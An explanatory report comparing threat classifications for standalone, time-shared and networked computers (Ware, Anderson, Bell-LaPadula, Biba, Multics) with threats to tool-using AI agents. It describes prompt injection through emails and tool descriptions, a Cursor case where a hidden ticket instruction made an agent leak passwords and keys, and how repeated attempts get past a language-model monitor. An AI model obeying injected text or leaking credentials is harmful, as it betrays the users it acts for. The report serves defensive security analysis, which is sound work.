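# What the move from standalone to networked computers teaches about classifying threats to AI agents

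## From locked machine rooms to networks, and from chatbots to agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a task by calling software tools in a loop, with limited human supervision. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, browsers and code repositories, and their security staff must decide which of the resulting dangers ordinary computer security already covers. People faced a similar question between the 1960s and the 1990s, as computers that had stood alone in locked rooms began to serve many users at once, then remote users, then anyone on an open network. Some dangers stayed the same, some grew, and some seemed new at the time. Enough years have passed to see which of those judgements were right.

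### The guarded room

Most computers of the 1950s and 1960s ran in batch mode. Users handed in jobs, operators grouped them, and the machine finished each one before starting the next. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), a report for the US Defense Department, pointed out that this arrangement had kept security simple because the system did not have to keep track of anything from one job to the next. Between jobs, the staff could also erase or remove sensitive material quickly and cheaply, and they could remove the tapes and disc packs and lock them up.

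Installations got the rest of their security from isolation. They put the whole system where outsiders could not easily enter, and handled tapes and printouts under much the same rules they already used for classified paper. Weissman called this the "sheltered" approach in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, a 1969 conference paper on a machine for classified work. It meant limiting who could enter the computer room and shielding the equipment so that nobody outside could pick up its electromagnetic radiation.

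Even in a locked machine room, one job's data could be exposed to another. Ware (1967), in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, noted that a batch machine usually held one program in memory at a time, but parts of other programs sat on its tapes and discs. A running job could read them by accident, or print out what an earlier job had left on a partly reused tape. The guard at the door kept strangers out, but someone still had to clear every level of storage between jobs to keep their data separate.

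### Sharing, distance and networks

Time-sharing ended the practice of running one job at a time. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who began working towards it at MIT in 1957, used the term for an operating system that lets each user behave as though in sole control of a computer (*Reminiscences on the history of time sharing*, 1983). The system interrupts each job after a short interval, saves its place, gives the processor to the next job and later resumes the interrupted job where it left off. The switching is so fast that users rarely notice it. Several groups had working versions by 1962. Corbató (1962) ranked time-sharing as the third major change in computer use in a dozen years, after early hardware work and the arrival of compilers.

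Time-sharing was economically attractive because it let many people use one expensive machine at once. But it ended the assumption that a computer had one user at a time. Programs belonging to people with different rights now shared the same memory, and the system had access to files of different sensitivity at the same time, so a guard at the machine room door could no longer keep them separate.

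Remote terminals, typewriter-like consoles at the end of a communication line, removed a different assumption, that users were in a known location. In the machine room, a person's presence was fair evidence of permission, because somebody had let that person in. A terminal could be in another building or city, so the central processor, as Ware put it in 1967, "must make certain with whom it is conversing". The line was also new equipment that ran outside the guarded area. As of 1969, nobody had certified a time-sharing system for classified use with remote users of mixed clearance, which Weissman attributed to the size of the combined problem.

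A packet network goes further by letting any machine on it exchange data with any other without a dedicated line. It cuts data into small addressed blocks, called packets, which switching computers forward over shared lines. The ARPANET, a research network funded by the Defense Department's research agency, joined computers at many separate institutions this way. An organisation with remote terminals could still decide who got one. Once it joined a network, it received requests from machines that other people owned and ran by their own rules, so it also no longer knew who owned the machine at the other end.

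Some sites kept relying on physical security after they joined a network. In December 1973, Metcalfe warned the network's operators in a one-page note, *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*, that sites "used to physical limitations on machine access" had not secured themselves against remote use. People chose their initials as passwords. The network's dial-in machines served callers without identifying them, and the machines' telephone numbers circulated freely.

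### What an AI agent does

A chatbot answers text with text, and a person decides what to do with the answer. In an agent, the model's output goes to software that acts on it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as a process in which the user states a task in ordinary language and the model completes it by calling tools repeatedly. The US standards agency NIST makes a similar distinction. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. The request covers only systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves, which excludes ordinary chatbots.

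Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to find mentions of an event in recent email, summarise them and save the summary to a file. With an outgoing message added at the end, the run goes like this:

1. The user types the request. The scaffolding joins it to the developer's standing instructions and to descriptions of the available tools, and passes the whole to the model as text.
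2. The model outputs a tool call, which is a request that software outside the model carry something out. Here the request is to search the past week's email. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the results, a list of senders and subject lines, to the text. **Outside text enters.**
3. The model outputs calls to open five of the messages, and the scaffolding adds their full contents. **Outside text enters**, this time in bulk.
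4. The model composes a summary and outputs a call to save it. The scaffolding writes the file. **An action leaves.**
5. The model outputs a call to send the summary to a colleague of the user. **An action leaves**, and it ends on a machine that the user does not control.
6. The model outputs a closing message to the user in place of a tool call, and the loop stops.

The model only produces text. The scaffolding turns some of that text into operations on the mailbox or the disk, so it is a natural place to put a check. Outside text can also enter as early as step 1, when the model reads the tool descriptions. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools, and a stranger may have written the descriptions of those tools.

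Steps 3 and 5 matter most for security, because the same model performs both. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as their main difficulty in deciding where to place safeguards, since one component both processes untrusted content and makes up the actions as it goes. When the model composes the outgoing message, it works from the user's request and five emails by other people. A sentence in one of those emails may change what the agent sends and to whom, which is called prompt injection. The person giving the task is a single user, at a known desk, with a mailbox that is clearly theirs. The machine room's three assumptions therefore all hold for that person, but strangers wrote most of what the agent acts on.

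### A small vocabulary

A *threat* is a way that a system or the people who rely on it could be harmed, whether or not anyone intends the harm. A thief is a threat, and so is an operator who mounts the wrong tape. A *control* is a measure that prevents, limits or detects a threat, such as a lock, a password or a log that somebody reads.

A *principal* is a person, program or organisation on whose behalf a request is made. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. It distinguishes authenticating, which means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, from authorising, which means granting a principal access to something. In the email run, the user is a principal but the senders of the five messages are not, at least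 for this task, even though their words appear in the same text as the user's.

A *trust boundary* is a line where incoming data or requests need checking because there is no good reason to trust their source. The wall of the machine room was a visible trust boundary. In the email run, one lies between the contents of the mailbox and the model, and another between the model's tool calls and the software that executes them.

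The *trusted computing base* consists of the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security rules to hold. Fewer parts are better, since any of them can fail. Christodorescu and colleagues object that in many agents the model itself is part of this base, even though it can produce different outputs from the same input.

*Least privilege* is the rule that a program or user gets only the access its task needs. Suppose a user tells an agent to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a service for hosting code. As Christodorescu and colleagues interpret the rule, the agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but not access the rest of GitLab or the user's browser session. The rule is hard to apply to agents because nobody can list the permissions an agent needs until the user has typed the task, whereas the maker of a phone app can list the app's permissions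 before anyone installs it.

### Carried over, amplified or new

This report compares the two periods by sorting threats into three categories. A threat has *carried over* if its mechanism is unchanged and the old control still stops it. It is *amplified* if the mechanism is unchanged but more attackers, longer reach or greater speed mean that the old control needs strengthening or moving. It is *new* if it depends on a component or relationship that was absent before, and if harm would remain even with the old controls fully applied.

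A control counts as "fully" addressing a threat only if the system can still do its work with the control in place. This excludes unplugging the network, which would stop every attack that comes over it, and taking away an agent's tools, which would turn it back into a chatbot.

This scheme is the report's own, and no standards body has adopted it, but similar ones exist. NIST separates risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in login mechanisms or memory management, from novel ones that arise from the agent's machine-learning model. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) distinguishes novel failure modes from existing ones that agents amplify. A third label is useful because each kind of threat needs a different response. A carried-over threat calls for installing an existing defense, an amplified one for engineering, and a new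 one for research.

Chen, Paxson and Katz (2010) examined the security worries about cloud computing, the renting of shared machines over the internet, and argued that few of them were fundamentally new. Many looked new only in comparison with the computing of the previous several years, and had already been dealt with in the time-sharing era. This is a good reason to count as "old" any control known before the change in question, including controls from neighbouring fields, and not only those used in the last generation of products.

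The physical theft of a tape from the machine room remained the same threat, with the same controls, after time-sharing arrived. A thief can carry off a reel, or borrow it for long enough to copy it. The controls are a locked store, a record of every reel and a guard who knows who may come in. *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls* (Ware, 1970) still listed the protection of storage media, including removable media, among the five technical safeguards that a shared system needed. The risk that remains with these controls in place is a dishonest employee with a key, and that risk also existed before time-sharing.

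But a user at a remote terminal might get the same information by having the computer copy the file, without going near the reel. In 1967 Ware rightly listed this possibility separately from theft, because a locked cupboard does not prevent it. The test applies to mechanisms, so it gives no clear answer when threats are grouped by outcome, as they are if both of these go under "loss of data".

A wiretap on a terminal line is harder to classify. It meets one half of the definition of a new threat, because it depends on a line that a batch machine with no outside connections did not have. It does not meet the other half, because the remedies were already known. Ware's 1970 report compared tapping an unprotected computer line to bugging a telephone call, and Weissman could describe communication security as "an established field of study". If an installation encrypted the traffic or physically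 protected the circuit along the whole length of every line, an eavesdropper would hear nothing usable, and no harm would remain that a telephone engineer would not recognise. The threat was amplified because more wire was exposed and the traffic on it was more valuable, so protection that once stopped at the wall of the computer room had to extend to the terminal. This label does not depend on whether a given installation in 1970 had actually encrypted its lines.

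## The first threat lists for shared computers, 1967 to 1972

In the 1960s a US defence contractor was using a large computer for classified work on a fighter aircraft and wanted to sell time on the same machine to local businesses. Ware (1987) recalled in *Computer Security Policy Issues* that the case involved some 1,500 terminals for commercial accounts, all in unprotected places. Other contractors had also asked the Defense Department for guidance, but it had no adequate policy to give them.

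*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), a history of a later government security standard, reports that the department responded by commissioning a study of how to secure such systems. Its research agency also paid for a prototype operating system that could protect classified information.

### The 1967 conference session

Willis Ware, of the RAND Corporation research institute, had by then organised a session on the subject at a computer conference in Atlantic City in April 1967. Defence agencies had discussed computer security among themselves for years, but Ware remembered that most people who ran computers had never heard it raised at a professional meeting. Practitioners and historians widely treat the session and the study that followed as the start of the field. Misa's *Computer Security Discourse at RAND, SDC, and NSA (1958-1970)* connects both to two earlier time-sharing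 systems, one at the System Development Corporation and one at the National Security Agency.

Ware opened with a diagram of a typical shared computer, from the stored files through the central processor and a switching centre to the remote terminals, and marked the places where information could escape. The diagram included people as well as equipment. An operator could replace the program that supervised all the others with a doctored copy. A maintenance engineer could learn how the protections worked while tracing a fault, then rewire the machine to bypass them. Someone could even work out what a terminal had printed from its printer ribbon. Ware declined to rank these dangers, because a leak that was serious at one installation might be only a nuisance at another.

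In a second talk, Ware said that military systems and civilian systems holding private information needed similar technical precautions. But people who handled military secrets worked under common rules and penalties, while the customers of a commercial network might have no common authority over them. Ware expected civilian owners to treat protection as a trade-off, paying for it according to how much the information was worth to them. He expected an intruder to spend up to what the information was worth to the intruder.

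Petersen and Turn (1967), in *System Implications of Information Privacy*, went further by matching threats with countermeasures. Nobody could physically guard a long communication line, so encrypting the data was the only broadly effective defense against wiretapping. They also proposed electromagnetic shielding against radiation pickup, one-time passwords, systematic checks on the integrity of hardware, software and staff, and monitoring for suspiciously long sessions. One-time passwords addressed a weakness that Ware had also raised in his talk, that an eavesdropper could easily capture and reuse a permanent password.

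Petersen and Turn had no good answer for hardware breakdowns or for shielding the processor. Most of the other problems were practical engineering. By 1969 Weissman could describe a working system, ADEPT-50, with one-time passwords and an audit trail. In *Security of Computerized Information Systems*, Turn and Petersen (1970) condensed their list and put more weight on encryption of both stored files and communication lines. They also counted illicitly altering or destroying data as a threat, alongside copying it. Later military work tended to put copying first.

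### What the Ware report contained

The Defense Department's task force, chaired by Ware, began its study in October 1967. It included people from the CIA, the National Security Agency, universities and defence contractors. It finished its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, in early 1970. The department kept the report classified until 1975, and RAND published it in 1979. It is usually known as the Ware report.

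Ware's introduction stated that the basic problems of processing classified information on computers "are not new". Installations had already met them in batch processing. Sharing complicated these problems and drew attention to them, but they applied to every computer that held secrets.

The task force sorted vulnerabilities into three kinds. *Accidental disclosure* covered equipment failures, software faults and human mistakes that exposed information. *Deliberate penetration* covered covert attempts to obtain information, use the system for the attacker's benefit or make it unreliable. *Physical attack* meant open assault, such as a mob attacking the machine room, and the task force left it out of the study.

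Most of the detail concerned deliberate penetration, and Ware credited much of it to Petersen and Turn. A passive attacker only listened, for instance by tapping a line. An active one interfered:

- A legitimate user could guess at access codes. If every file had a four-digit code, any four digits might open somebody's file.
- A programmer could leave a *trap door*, a hidden way into the system that bypassed its controls. Developers often made these for their own convenience and meant to close them before the system went into use.
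- An attacker with an illegal terminal on the line could intercept a user's sign-off signal, cancel it and carry on in that user's place. The attacker could also work during pauses, while the user was idle but still connected.

The report then sorted the weak points, which it called leakage points, into five groups: physical surroundings, hardware, software, communication links and organisation. Ware warned against studying them only one at a time, because a hardware fault could create a weakness in the software, and two minor weaknesses in apparently unrelated areas could combine into a serious one. Almost any deliberate attack would need both a design flaw and a person in a position to exploit it.

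The task force answered the contractor's question by calling it "unwise at the present time" to serve cleared users and uncleared users on unprotected lines simultaneously if users could write their own programs. It accepted that many installations needed to do so anyway and offered recommendations for them. It also noted that two separate machines might be the cheapest safe arrangement for an installation that could divide its work between them.

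### Four levels of user capability

That advice depended on how much the system let its users do. Ware placed four types of system on a scale and argued that security controls became more difficult and complex as users could do more. The table lists present-day agents beside the four types.

| Type | What the user could do in 1970 | A comparable agent |
|---|---|---|
| I. File query | Run fixed programs, fill in their parameters and chain several together | Can only look up customer orders through fixed tools |
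| II. Interpretation | Write instructions that an interpreter carries out directly, keeping the user away from the machine itself | Submits its plan to a restricted interpreter |
| III. Limited languages | Write and run whole programs, but only in languages with an approved compiler | Writes and runs scripts in one restricted language, with no command line |
| IV. Full programming | Write any program, including new languages and compilers | Writes code, installs software and runs commands |

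Some agent defences correspond to the middle of the scale. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes several designs in terms borrowed from 1970s security. One of them, CaMeL, places an interpreter that follows fixed rules between the model and its tools. Another, Progent, applies explicit rules to each tool call. Both are meant to give an agent useful abilities without access to the whole machine, the same limit that separated Type II from Type IV.

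Ware's users at the top of the scale could control every resource except those that protective hardware put out of reach. Security then depends on the barrier around the user's programs. Coding agents are in much the same position. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which analyses agents as though they were operating systems, finds that most defences sit at the agent's boundary. These include sandboxes, which are enclosed environments that limit what programs can access on the host machine, and software that intercepts tool calls.

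The comparison is less exact than it looks in the table, partly because Ware's 1970 scale measured what the user could do, and the user was also the person to worry about. Someone who asks an agent to summarise email may have no programming skill. The model has the capability, and a stranger who writes one of the emails may be able to influence how the model uses it. The stranger has no account, so a scale for ranking an installation's users has no place for them.

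The scale also ranks control over the machine, which is a poor guide to how much harm an agent can do through its tools. An agent with two fixed tools, one that reads a mailbox and one that sends messages, is Type I because it cannot write code, but it can forward the mailbox to a competitor. A Type IV agent in an empty sandbox with no network connection can do less damage. Ware also listed other factors that determine how serious a vulnerability is, including the sensitivity of the information, the class of users and the skill of the design. An assessment of an agent needs to cover those factors as well as its type.

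An agent may also move up the scale without anyone deciding it should. If it can save a file to a folder from which another program runs scripts, it can use its file-writing tool to run programs it has written. Ware's types still work as a first check on how hard an agent will be to contain, provided the check covers what the agent's tools can do in combination.

### Anderson's hostile programmer

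Two years after the Ware report, the US Air Force wanted systems that people with different clearances could use at once, some of them from unprotected terminals. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) set out a research plan on behalf of a panel of ten. James Anderson had served on Ware's technical panel, and Weissman was on both Anderson's panel and the team that developed ADEPT-50.

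The panel started from a *malicious user*, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to take over the operating system. Most defence installations had avoided this problem by clearing every user for the most secret information on the machine, and they used locks, procedures and encrypted lines to protect against outsiders. Anderson observed that uniform clearance eliminated the insider threat only "by definition". Because every user was presumed trustworthy, nobody had shown that the software could resist an attack by one of them.

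Existing software could not resist a deliberate attack. Its designers had assumed a benign environment in which any apparent violation was an accident, and had dismissed deliberate attacks as unrealistic for commercial customers, so they had built controls only to limit the effects of errors. Anderson pointed out that a buyer could easily mistake these controls for security, since a time-sharing system must already protect its users from one another's faulty programs. That protection can still have gaps, which a faulty program runs into only by chance but a hostile programmer can look for.

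"Tiger teams", groups that organisations assigned to break into their own systems, had attacked both standard commercial systems and ones with added security. Every team Anderson knew of had succeeded. The panel still considered such attacks a poor test of security, because repairing the flaw a team found did not show that no others remained, and a failed attack might only mean that the team was not very good.

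The panel concluded from this that developers could not add security to a finished system piece by piece. They had to begin with an exact statement of what the system should enforce and build a mechanism to check every access against it. Anderson therefore criticized the Ware report for listing criteria that were necessary but not sufficient for security. The panel thought the list might even have done harm, because a buyer could tick off every item and still have a system that a competent programmer could take over.

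The panel expected the research, if it succeeded, to save the Air Force money on duplicate computers, guarded terminals and clearances that people needed only because of the machine they used. Anderson estimated that the plan might cut the cost of running systems that handled classified data by 20 to 40 percent.

Anderson also called the malicious user of a shared system "a new type of threat", whereas Ware stated that the basic problems were not new. Both were right, because Ware was describing an outcome that long predates computers, secrets reaching people who should not have them. The mechanism Anderson described was new: a program attacks the software separating it from other people's data while both are in the machine. A comparison of threats by mechanism therefore has to count this one as new.

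### The five groups of leakage points

Ware's five groups contain threats of different ages, so they need separate verdicts, first for the move to shared computers and then for agents.

The physical threats to the machine room carried over to shared computers, as did the theft of tapes. Terminals made the physical threat worse by adding more places to protect. Someone could hide a sensor in a terminal or read classified output over a user's shoulder. The organisation that controlled a terminal normally guarded it too, so Ware's task force wanted a central authority to set one standard for the whole system. Agents change little here, because a thief could already take a server or an unlocked laptop, and the same locks protect against it.

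Hardware faults were also an old threat, but sharing amplified it by giving the faults wider effects. One circuit, the bounds register, kept each program within its own part of memory. If it failed while several people's programs were in memory, one user might receive another's data. Engineers knew that duplicate components and error-detecting circuits were the remedies, but Ware noted that commercial machines had very little of either. The threat has carried over to agents because they run on the same shared servers as other software and depend on the same protections.

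Networking amplified threats to communication links, such as wiretapping. The switching centre added the risk of connecting the processor to the wrong terminal. AI agents also face eavesdropping on the line, and encryption still stops it. However, encryption protects a message only in transit. An email that contains a malicious instruction can travel over a perfectly secure connection and reach the model unchanged.

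The organisational group consisted of personnel clearances and operating procedures. Clearances were an established practice, but a shared computer had to apply them itself and relied on staff to enter them correctly. This amplified the threat, because a clerk's mistake that once affected one document could now open many files to the wrong person. Ware's task force responded by moving paper procedures into the machine. For example, a user would have to acknowledge receipt of each piece of classified information that appeared at the terminal.

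Many agents have no comparable step at which a person takes responsibility. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) surveyed 100 papers on agents for security work. Of the systems described, 95 percent could run fully autonomously, and only 13 percent had any point at which a human reviewed what the agent was doing. These were research systems, and companies may supervise commercial products more closely. Agents amplify an existing threat here. Supervisors have long approved consequential actions before subordinates took them, but an agent can act faster than anyone can follow, so its operators have to decide which actions should wait for approval.

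Sharing created a new threat in software. Ware considered the most serious risk to be incomplete design, which left loopholes the designers had not foreseen. Operating systems were already too large for anyone to test every combination of conditions, and an attacker could deliberately search them for loopholes. On a batch machine, the staff could remove everyone else's data before a suspect job ran. On a shared machine, they could not do that without ending the sharing, and they could not require clearance for every user without shutting out customers the system was meant to serve. Because the old controls worked only if the system stopped doing its job, the threat meets both parts of the definition of new.

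Agents amplify the threat from the same loopholes in ordinary software. The loopholes work as they did before, but attackers have better ways to search for them. The security agents in the 2026 survey were concentrated in software vulnerability work and offensive testing. Prompt injection is a separate problem because it requires no programming error and breaks no access rule, and none of the five groups in the 1970 report describes it.

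### What the authors foresaw and what they missed

In 1987, Ware thought that an installation could still do a good job of security by following the 1970 report. Ware also thought that the report had treated software thinly and had come a few years too early for sophisticated attacks through terminals. Its list of research needs left out software altogether. The report does define software trap doors and explain how programmers come to leave them, although Ware recalled that the idea had not yet entered the discussion.

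Anderson's panel took the idea further, warning of a threat even on systems that let most users run only finished applications. A dishonest developer could build a trap door into an application, and an accomplice could open it later by typing a particular string of characters, without writing any code. This is the closest the early lists came to an attack through text alone, though someone still had to tamper with the program beforehand, which prompt injection does not require.

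Networks were the largest omission. The task force included Lawrence Roberts, who was running the ARPANET project, but its diagram of threats showed one central computer with terminals attached. Ware wrote in a message in 2000 that the diagram had held true until networking became a major activity. The Air Force panel saw part of the problem. Anderson noted growing pressure to link separate computers and warned that the danger was easy to overlook because an exchange between two machines appeared safe.

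The task force's members also had a particular enemy in mind, a foreign intelligence service with money and patience, and none of them represented commercial users. By 1987 Ware believed that businesses, and the payroll and supply offices of the armed forces, had more to fear from opportunistic fraud by their own staff. For them, keeping records correct often mattered more than keeping them secret. Ware's 1967 talk had given civilian systems equal attention, and Turn and Petersen had listed the alteration of data, so researchers already knew about these concerns before the defence work narrowed their focus. Anderson turned to insider misuse in a 1980 study.

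The last omission came from the task force's deliberate choice to model its access controls on the rules for paper documents. The task force did this because people who had spent their careers with classified paper would have to trust the new systems. In 1987 Ware still thought this wise, but he acknowledged that the paper rules had no concept of an automated process working on a user's behalf. A clerk can be held to account for requesting a file, but a program's request may reflect the wishes of its user, its author, or someone whose data it has just read.

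## Checking every access

Anderson's panel found that in each of the successful attacks of the early 1970s, a program reached data or code that its user had no right to. Sometimes the attacker's program did this itself, and sometimes the operating system did it on the program's behalf. Many machines had hardware that kept user programs inside their own memory but often did not apply the same limits to the operating system. The panel proposed checking every access by every program, including the operating system, against a list of what the user had permission to reach.

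### The reference monitor

Anderson gave the name *reference monitor* to the part of a system that makes these checks, and traced the idea to earlier work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning. A reference is any attempt by a running program to read, change or execute something. If a clerk runs a program that asks for the salary file, the monitor looks up whether the clerk may read that file, then passes the request on or refuses it. Anderson set three requirements:

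- It must be tamper-proof. A program that could edit the monitor, or its list of permissions, could approve its own requests.
- It must run on every access. A single unchecked route to the salary file makes the checks on all the other routes pointless.
- It must be small enough to test, exhaustively if necessary. Anderson explained that this meant small enough to prove correct.

The panel required the monitor to be small enough to examine fully because operating systems had grown too large for that. If one small part enforced all the security rules and nothing else could alter it, mistakes elsewhere would matter much less. A faulty printing routine might ruin a print job, but it could not open another user's file. The panel called this part the *security kernel*. It contained the monitor and the programs that updated the list of permissions.

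Checking every reference in software would have badly slowed a general-purpose computer, so the panel preferred computers that did it in hardware. These computers gave each block of memory a *descriptor*, a protected record of where the block was and whether a given program could read, write or execute it. The processor checked the descriptor on every reference. The panel recommended building its prototype on Multics, a time-sharing system from MIT that Honeywell sold on a computer of this kind.

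Anderson pointed out that a monitor only restricts running programs. Somebody still had to decide who should have access to what, check that users were who they claimed to be, and protect the building and the communication lines.

### Eight principles for designers

Saltzer and Schroeder, who worked on Multics, put the monitor's requirements into a broader set of design principles in their 1975 tutorial.

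| Principle | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protection simple and small | One short routine handles all file permissions, so a reviewer can read all of it |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule grants it | A new employee can open no files until a manager grants access |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object | An employee dismissed at noon cannot open a file at one o'clock |
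| Open design | Do not rely on attackers' ignorance of the design | The encryption method is public and only the key is secret |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where one would be risky | Two bank officers must approve a large transfer |
| Least privilege | Give each program only the access it needs | A backup program can read files but not change them |
| Least common mechanism | Minimise the machinery that users share | Each customer has a separate folder for temporary files |
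| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy to use correctly | A sharing menu lists in plain words who can open a document |

Several of these principles are now routine. Encryption standards are public, and many companies require a second programmer to approve a change before it goes live. Christodorescu and colleagues give two everyday examples of least privilege. Android gives each phone app its own part of the file system and keeps it out of the rest. On Linux computers, SELinux lets administrators set which requests each program may make of the operating system. Such access policies usually block anything they do not list, which is the fail-safe default.

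The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, now gives the same advice for agents. Its *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends that companies deploying agents use established controls such as sandboxes, least-privilege access and audit logs.

Designers have found other principles harder to follow. They gave up economy of mechanism to meet demand for features, and the Linux kernel now has tens of millions of lines of code, nearly all of it running with full privileges. Small kernels are possible, and in 2009 Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines, correctly implements its specification. But most people use systems built on much larger kernels.

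Complete mediation takes time, so systems often save the result of a check. Unix and its descendants check a user's permission when a program opens a file, then let the program keep reading even if the owner withdraws permission a minute later. The principle of least common mechanism conflicts with the economic case for sharing computers.

Psychological acceptability may be the hardest principle to apply to agents. An agent can ask its user to approve each risky step, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the user may have neither the expertise nor the patience to judge every request. In one attack on the code editor Cursor, an instruction hidden in a work ticket made the agent leak passwords and keys. The attack worked only if the developer had turned off some or all of the approval prompts, which Cursor allowed as a convenience.

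### Rules for what happens after access

A monitor that checks each access against a list of permissions can still let secrets out. Suppose an officer is allowed to read a secret file and write to a public one. A stranger's program running with the officer's permissions could copy the secret file into the public one, and the monitor would allow both the read and the write.

Saltzer and Schroeder ranked protection schemes by what they could enforce. Systems with no real protection ranked lowest, followed by systems that kept users completely apart, and then systems that listed who could use each file and how. The most ambitious level, "putting strings on information", meant controlling how information was used after its release. In their example, a taxpayer gives income figures to a tax adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a company that compiles mailing lists.

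David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the research organisation MITRE, worked out rules of this kind for military secrets in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). A *subject* is a running program and an *object* is something it uses, such as a file. Each has a level, for instance Secret or Top Secret:

- read only if level(subject) ≥ level(object)
- write only if level(object) ≥ level(subject)

The reading rule matches how clearances ordinarily work. The writing rule stops the stranger's program, because a subject that can read secrets cannot write to a public file. The US government later built these rules into the Orange Book, its standard for secure computers.

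Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, saw that the same approach could protect information from corruption. In *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), levels measure how far something can be trusted, and the inequalities are reversed:

- read only if integrity(object) ≥ integrity(subject)
- write only if integrity(subject) ≥ integrity(object)

A trusted program therefore cannot take in unreliable data, and an unreliable program cannot alter trusted data.

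Suppose an agent reads a private email and then a public web page. We can rate the agent and both sources on two scales, privacy (1 for private, 0 for public) and trust (1 for trusted, 0 for untrusted). The agent works for the user with private data, so it starts at 1 on both. The email is private and comes from a colleague the user trusts, so it is also 1 on both. The web page is public and anyone could have written it, so it is 0 on both.

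| The agent's step | Secrecy (Bell-LaPadula) | Integrity (Biba) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Allowed, 1 ≥ 1 | Allowed, 1 ≥ 1 |
| Read the web page | Allowed, 1 ≥ 0 | Refused, 0 is less than 1 |
| Post a comment on the page | Refused, 0 is less than 1 | Allowed, 1 ≥ 0 |
| Save a note in the user's trusted private folder | Allowed, 1 ≥ 1 | Allowed, 1 ≥ 1 |

The secrecy rules keep the email's contents off the public page, and the integrity rules keep the page's text from influencing an agent that can act for the user. Together they would prevent most of the harm from prompt injection, but the agent could no longer do most of its work, because it could not read the web or post to it.

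The secrecy rules are even stricter than the table shows. To fetch a page, the agent has to send a request to a public server, and the address in that request can contain private text. Fetching therefore counts as writing too, and the rules would forbid it. One solution is to start the agent at level 0 and raise its level when it reads something private. It could then fetch the page before reading the email, but not after. Weissman's ADEPT-50 had already used a rising level like this to classify the files a session produced.

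Biba described a similar adjustment for integrity, in which a subject may read untrusted material but then drops to that material's level. After reading both the email and the page, the agent would have secrecy level 1 and integrity level 0. It could write only to private, untrusted places, such as a folder of drafts for the user to review. Most people's email comes partly from strangers, so many agents would drop to integrity level 0 before they opened a web page.

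A more precise system would track which sentences in the agent's output came from which source. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for a language model, because it processes all its input together. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a follow-up to work by Christodorescu and colleagues, the only safe assumption at present is that every output carries the labels of every input. After a few steps everything has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. Designs such as CaMeL and FIDES try to avoid this by keeping untrusted data away from the agent's planning.

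Military systems had a related problem, since information tended to move to higher classification levels until a person reclassified it. The established remedy is to allow exceptions. *Declassification* releases a particular piece of secret information, and *endorsement* lets a system treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted. Both depend on someone who can judge when an exception is safe.

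### Breaking into Multics

While theorists were writing these rules, two Air Force officers tested how close an existing system, Multics, came to meeting them. The Air Force was considering it for a Pentagon computing centre that handled Secret and Top Secret data. Multics was a promising candidate because its designers had planned for security from the start and arranged its software in concentric rings, with the most privileged code at the centre and users' programs further out.

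In *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), Paul Karger and Roger Schell described how they broke into it anyway. They worked mainly on an older Honeywell machine, the 645, and did some early tests on its replacement, the 6180. They found usable flaws in the hardware, the software and the way people ran the system:

- They wrote a program that kept attempting forbidden operations. While experimenting with it, they came across a sequence of instructions for which the 645 skipped its access check.
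- The operating system checked the addresses that users' programs passed to it, but an attacker could construct one that changed between the check and its use.
- To save time, the designers had put a routine with full hardware privileges within reach of users' programs. An attacker could enter it at a point its programmers had not intended.

Flaws like these let an ordinary user read the password file and alter the log meant to record such intrusions. Karger and Schell concluded that Multics could not safely serve a mixture of cleared and uncleared users. They still considered it significantly better than other systems of its time, acceptable where everyone had at least a Secret clearance, and a good base for a more secure system.

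The study could not establish how many flaws remained. Anderson's panel had already pointed out this limit in tiger-team attacks. Saltzer and Schroeder called preventing all unauthorised releases a "negative kind of requirement", because meeting it means showing that there is no way to get the information. Testing alone cannot show this. Suppose a flaw appears only after ten specific instructions in a row, on a machine with 100 instructions. There are 100^10 possible sequences, and a tester trying a million every second would need about three million years to try them all.

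This was why Anderson's panel wanted a monitor small enough to prove correct. A proof can cover all the sequences at once, but only for the properties someone thought to specify.

### When the checker is a language model

Many agents rely on a model to enforce their security rules. A developer may instruct the model never to send files outside the company and add no other barrier. Or a second model may review each action the first one proposes and approve or reject it. In both cases a model acts as the reference monitor, which makes it part of the trusted computing base.

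Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to building on a processor feature called the no-execute bit, which stops a computer from running data as if it were a program. Other defences can depend on this feature only because it works every time. A model's answers vary, and nobody can prove that the model will always apply a rule correctly.

They give the example of a monitor that correctly refuses 99 percent of forbidden requests. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That chance passes 50 percent at the 69th attempt and reaches about 63 percent by the 100th and about 99 percent by the 500th. To keep the risk over 500 attempts below 1 percent, the monitor could fail no more than about once in 50,000 attempts.

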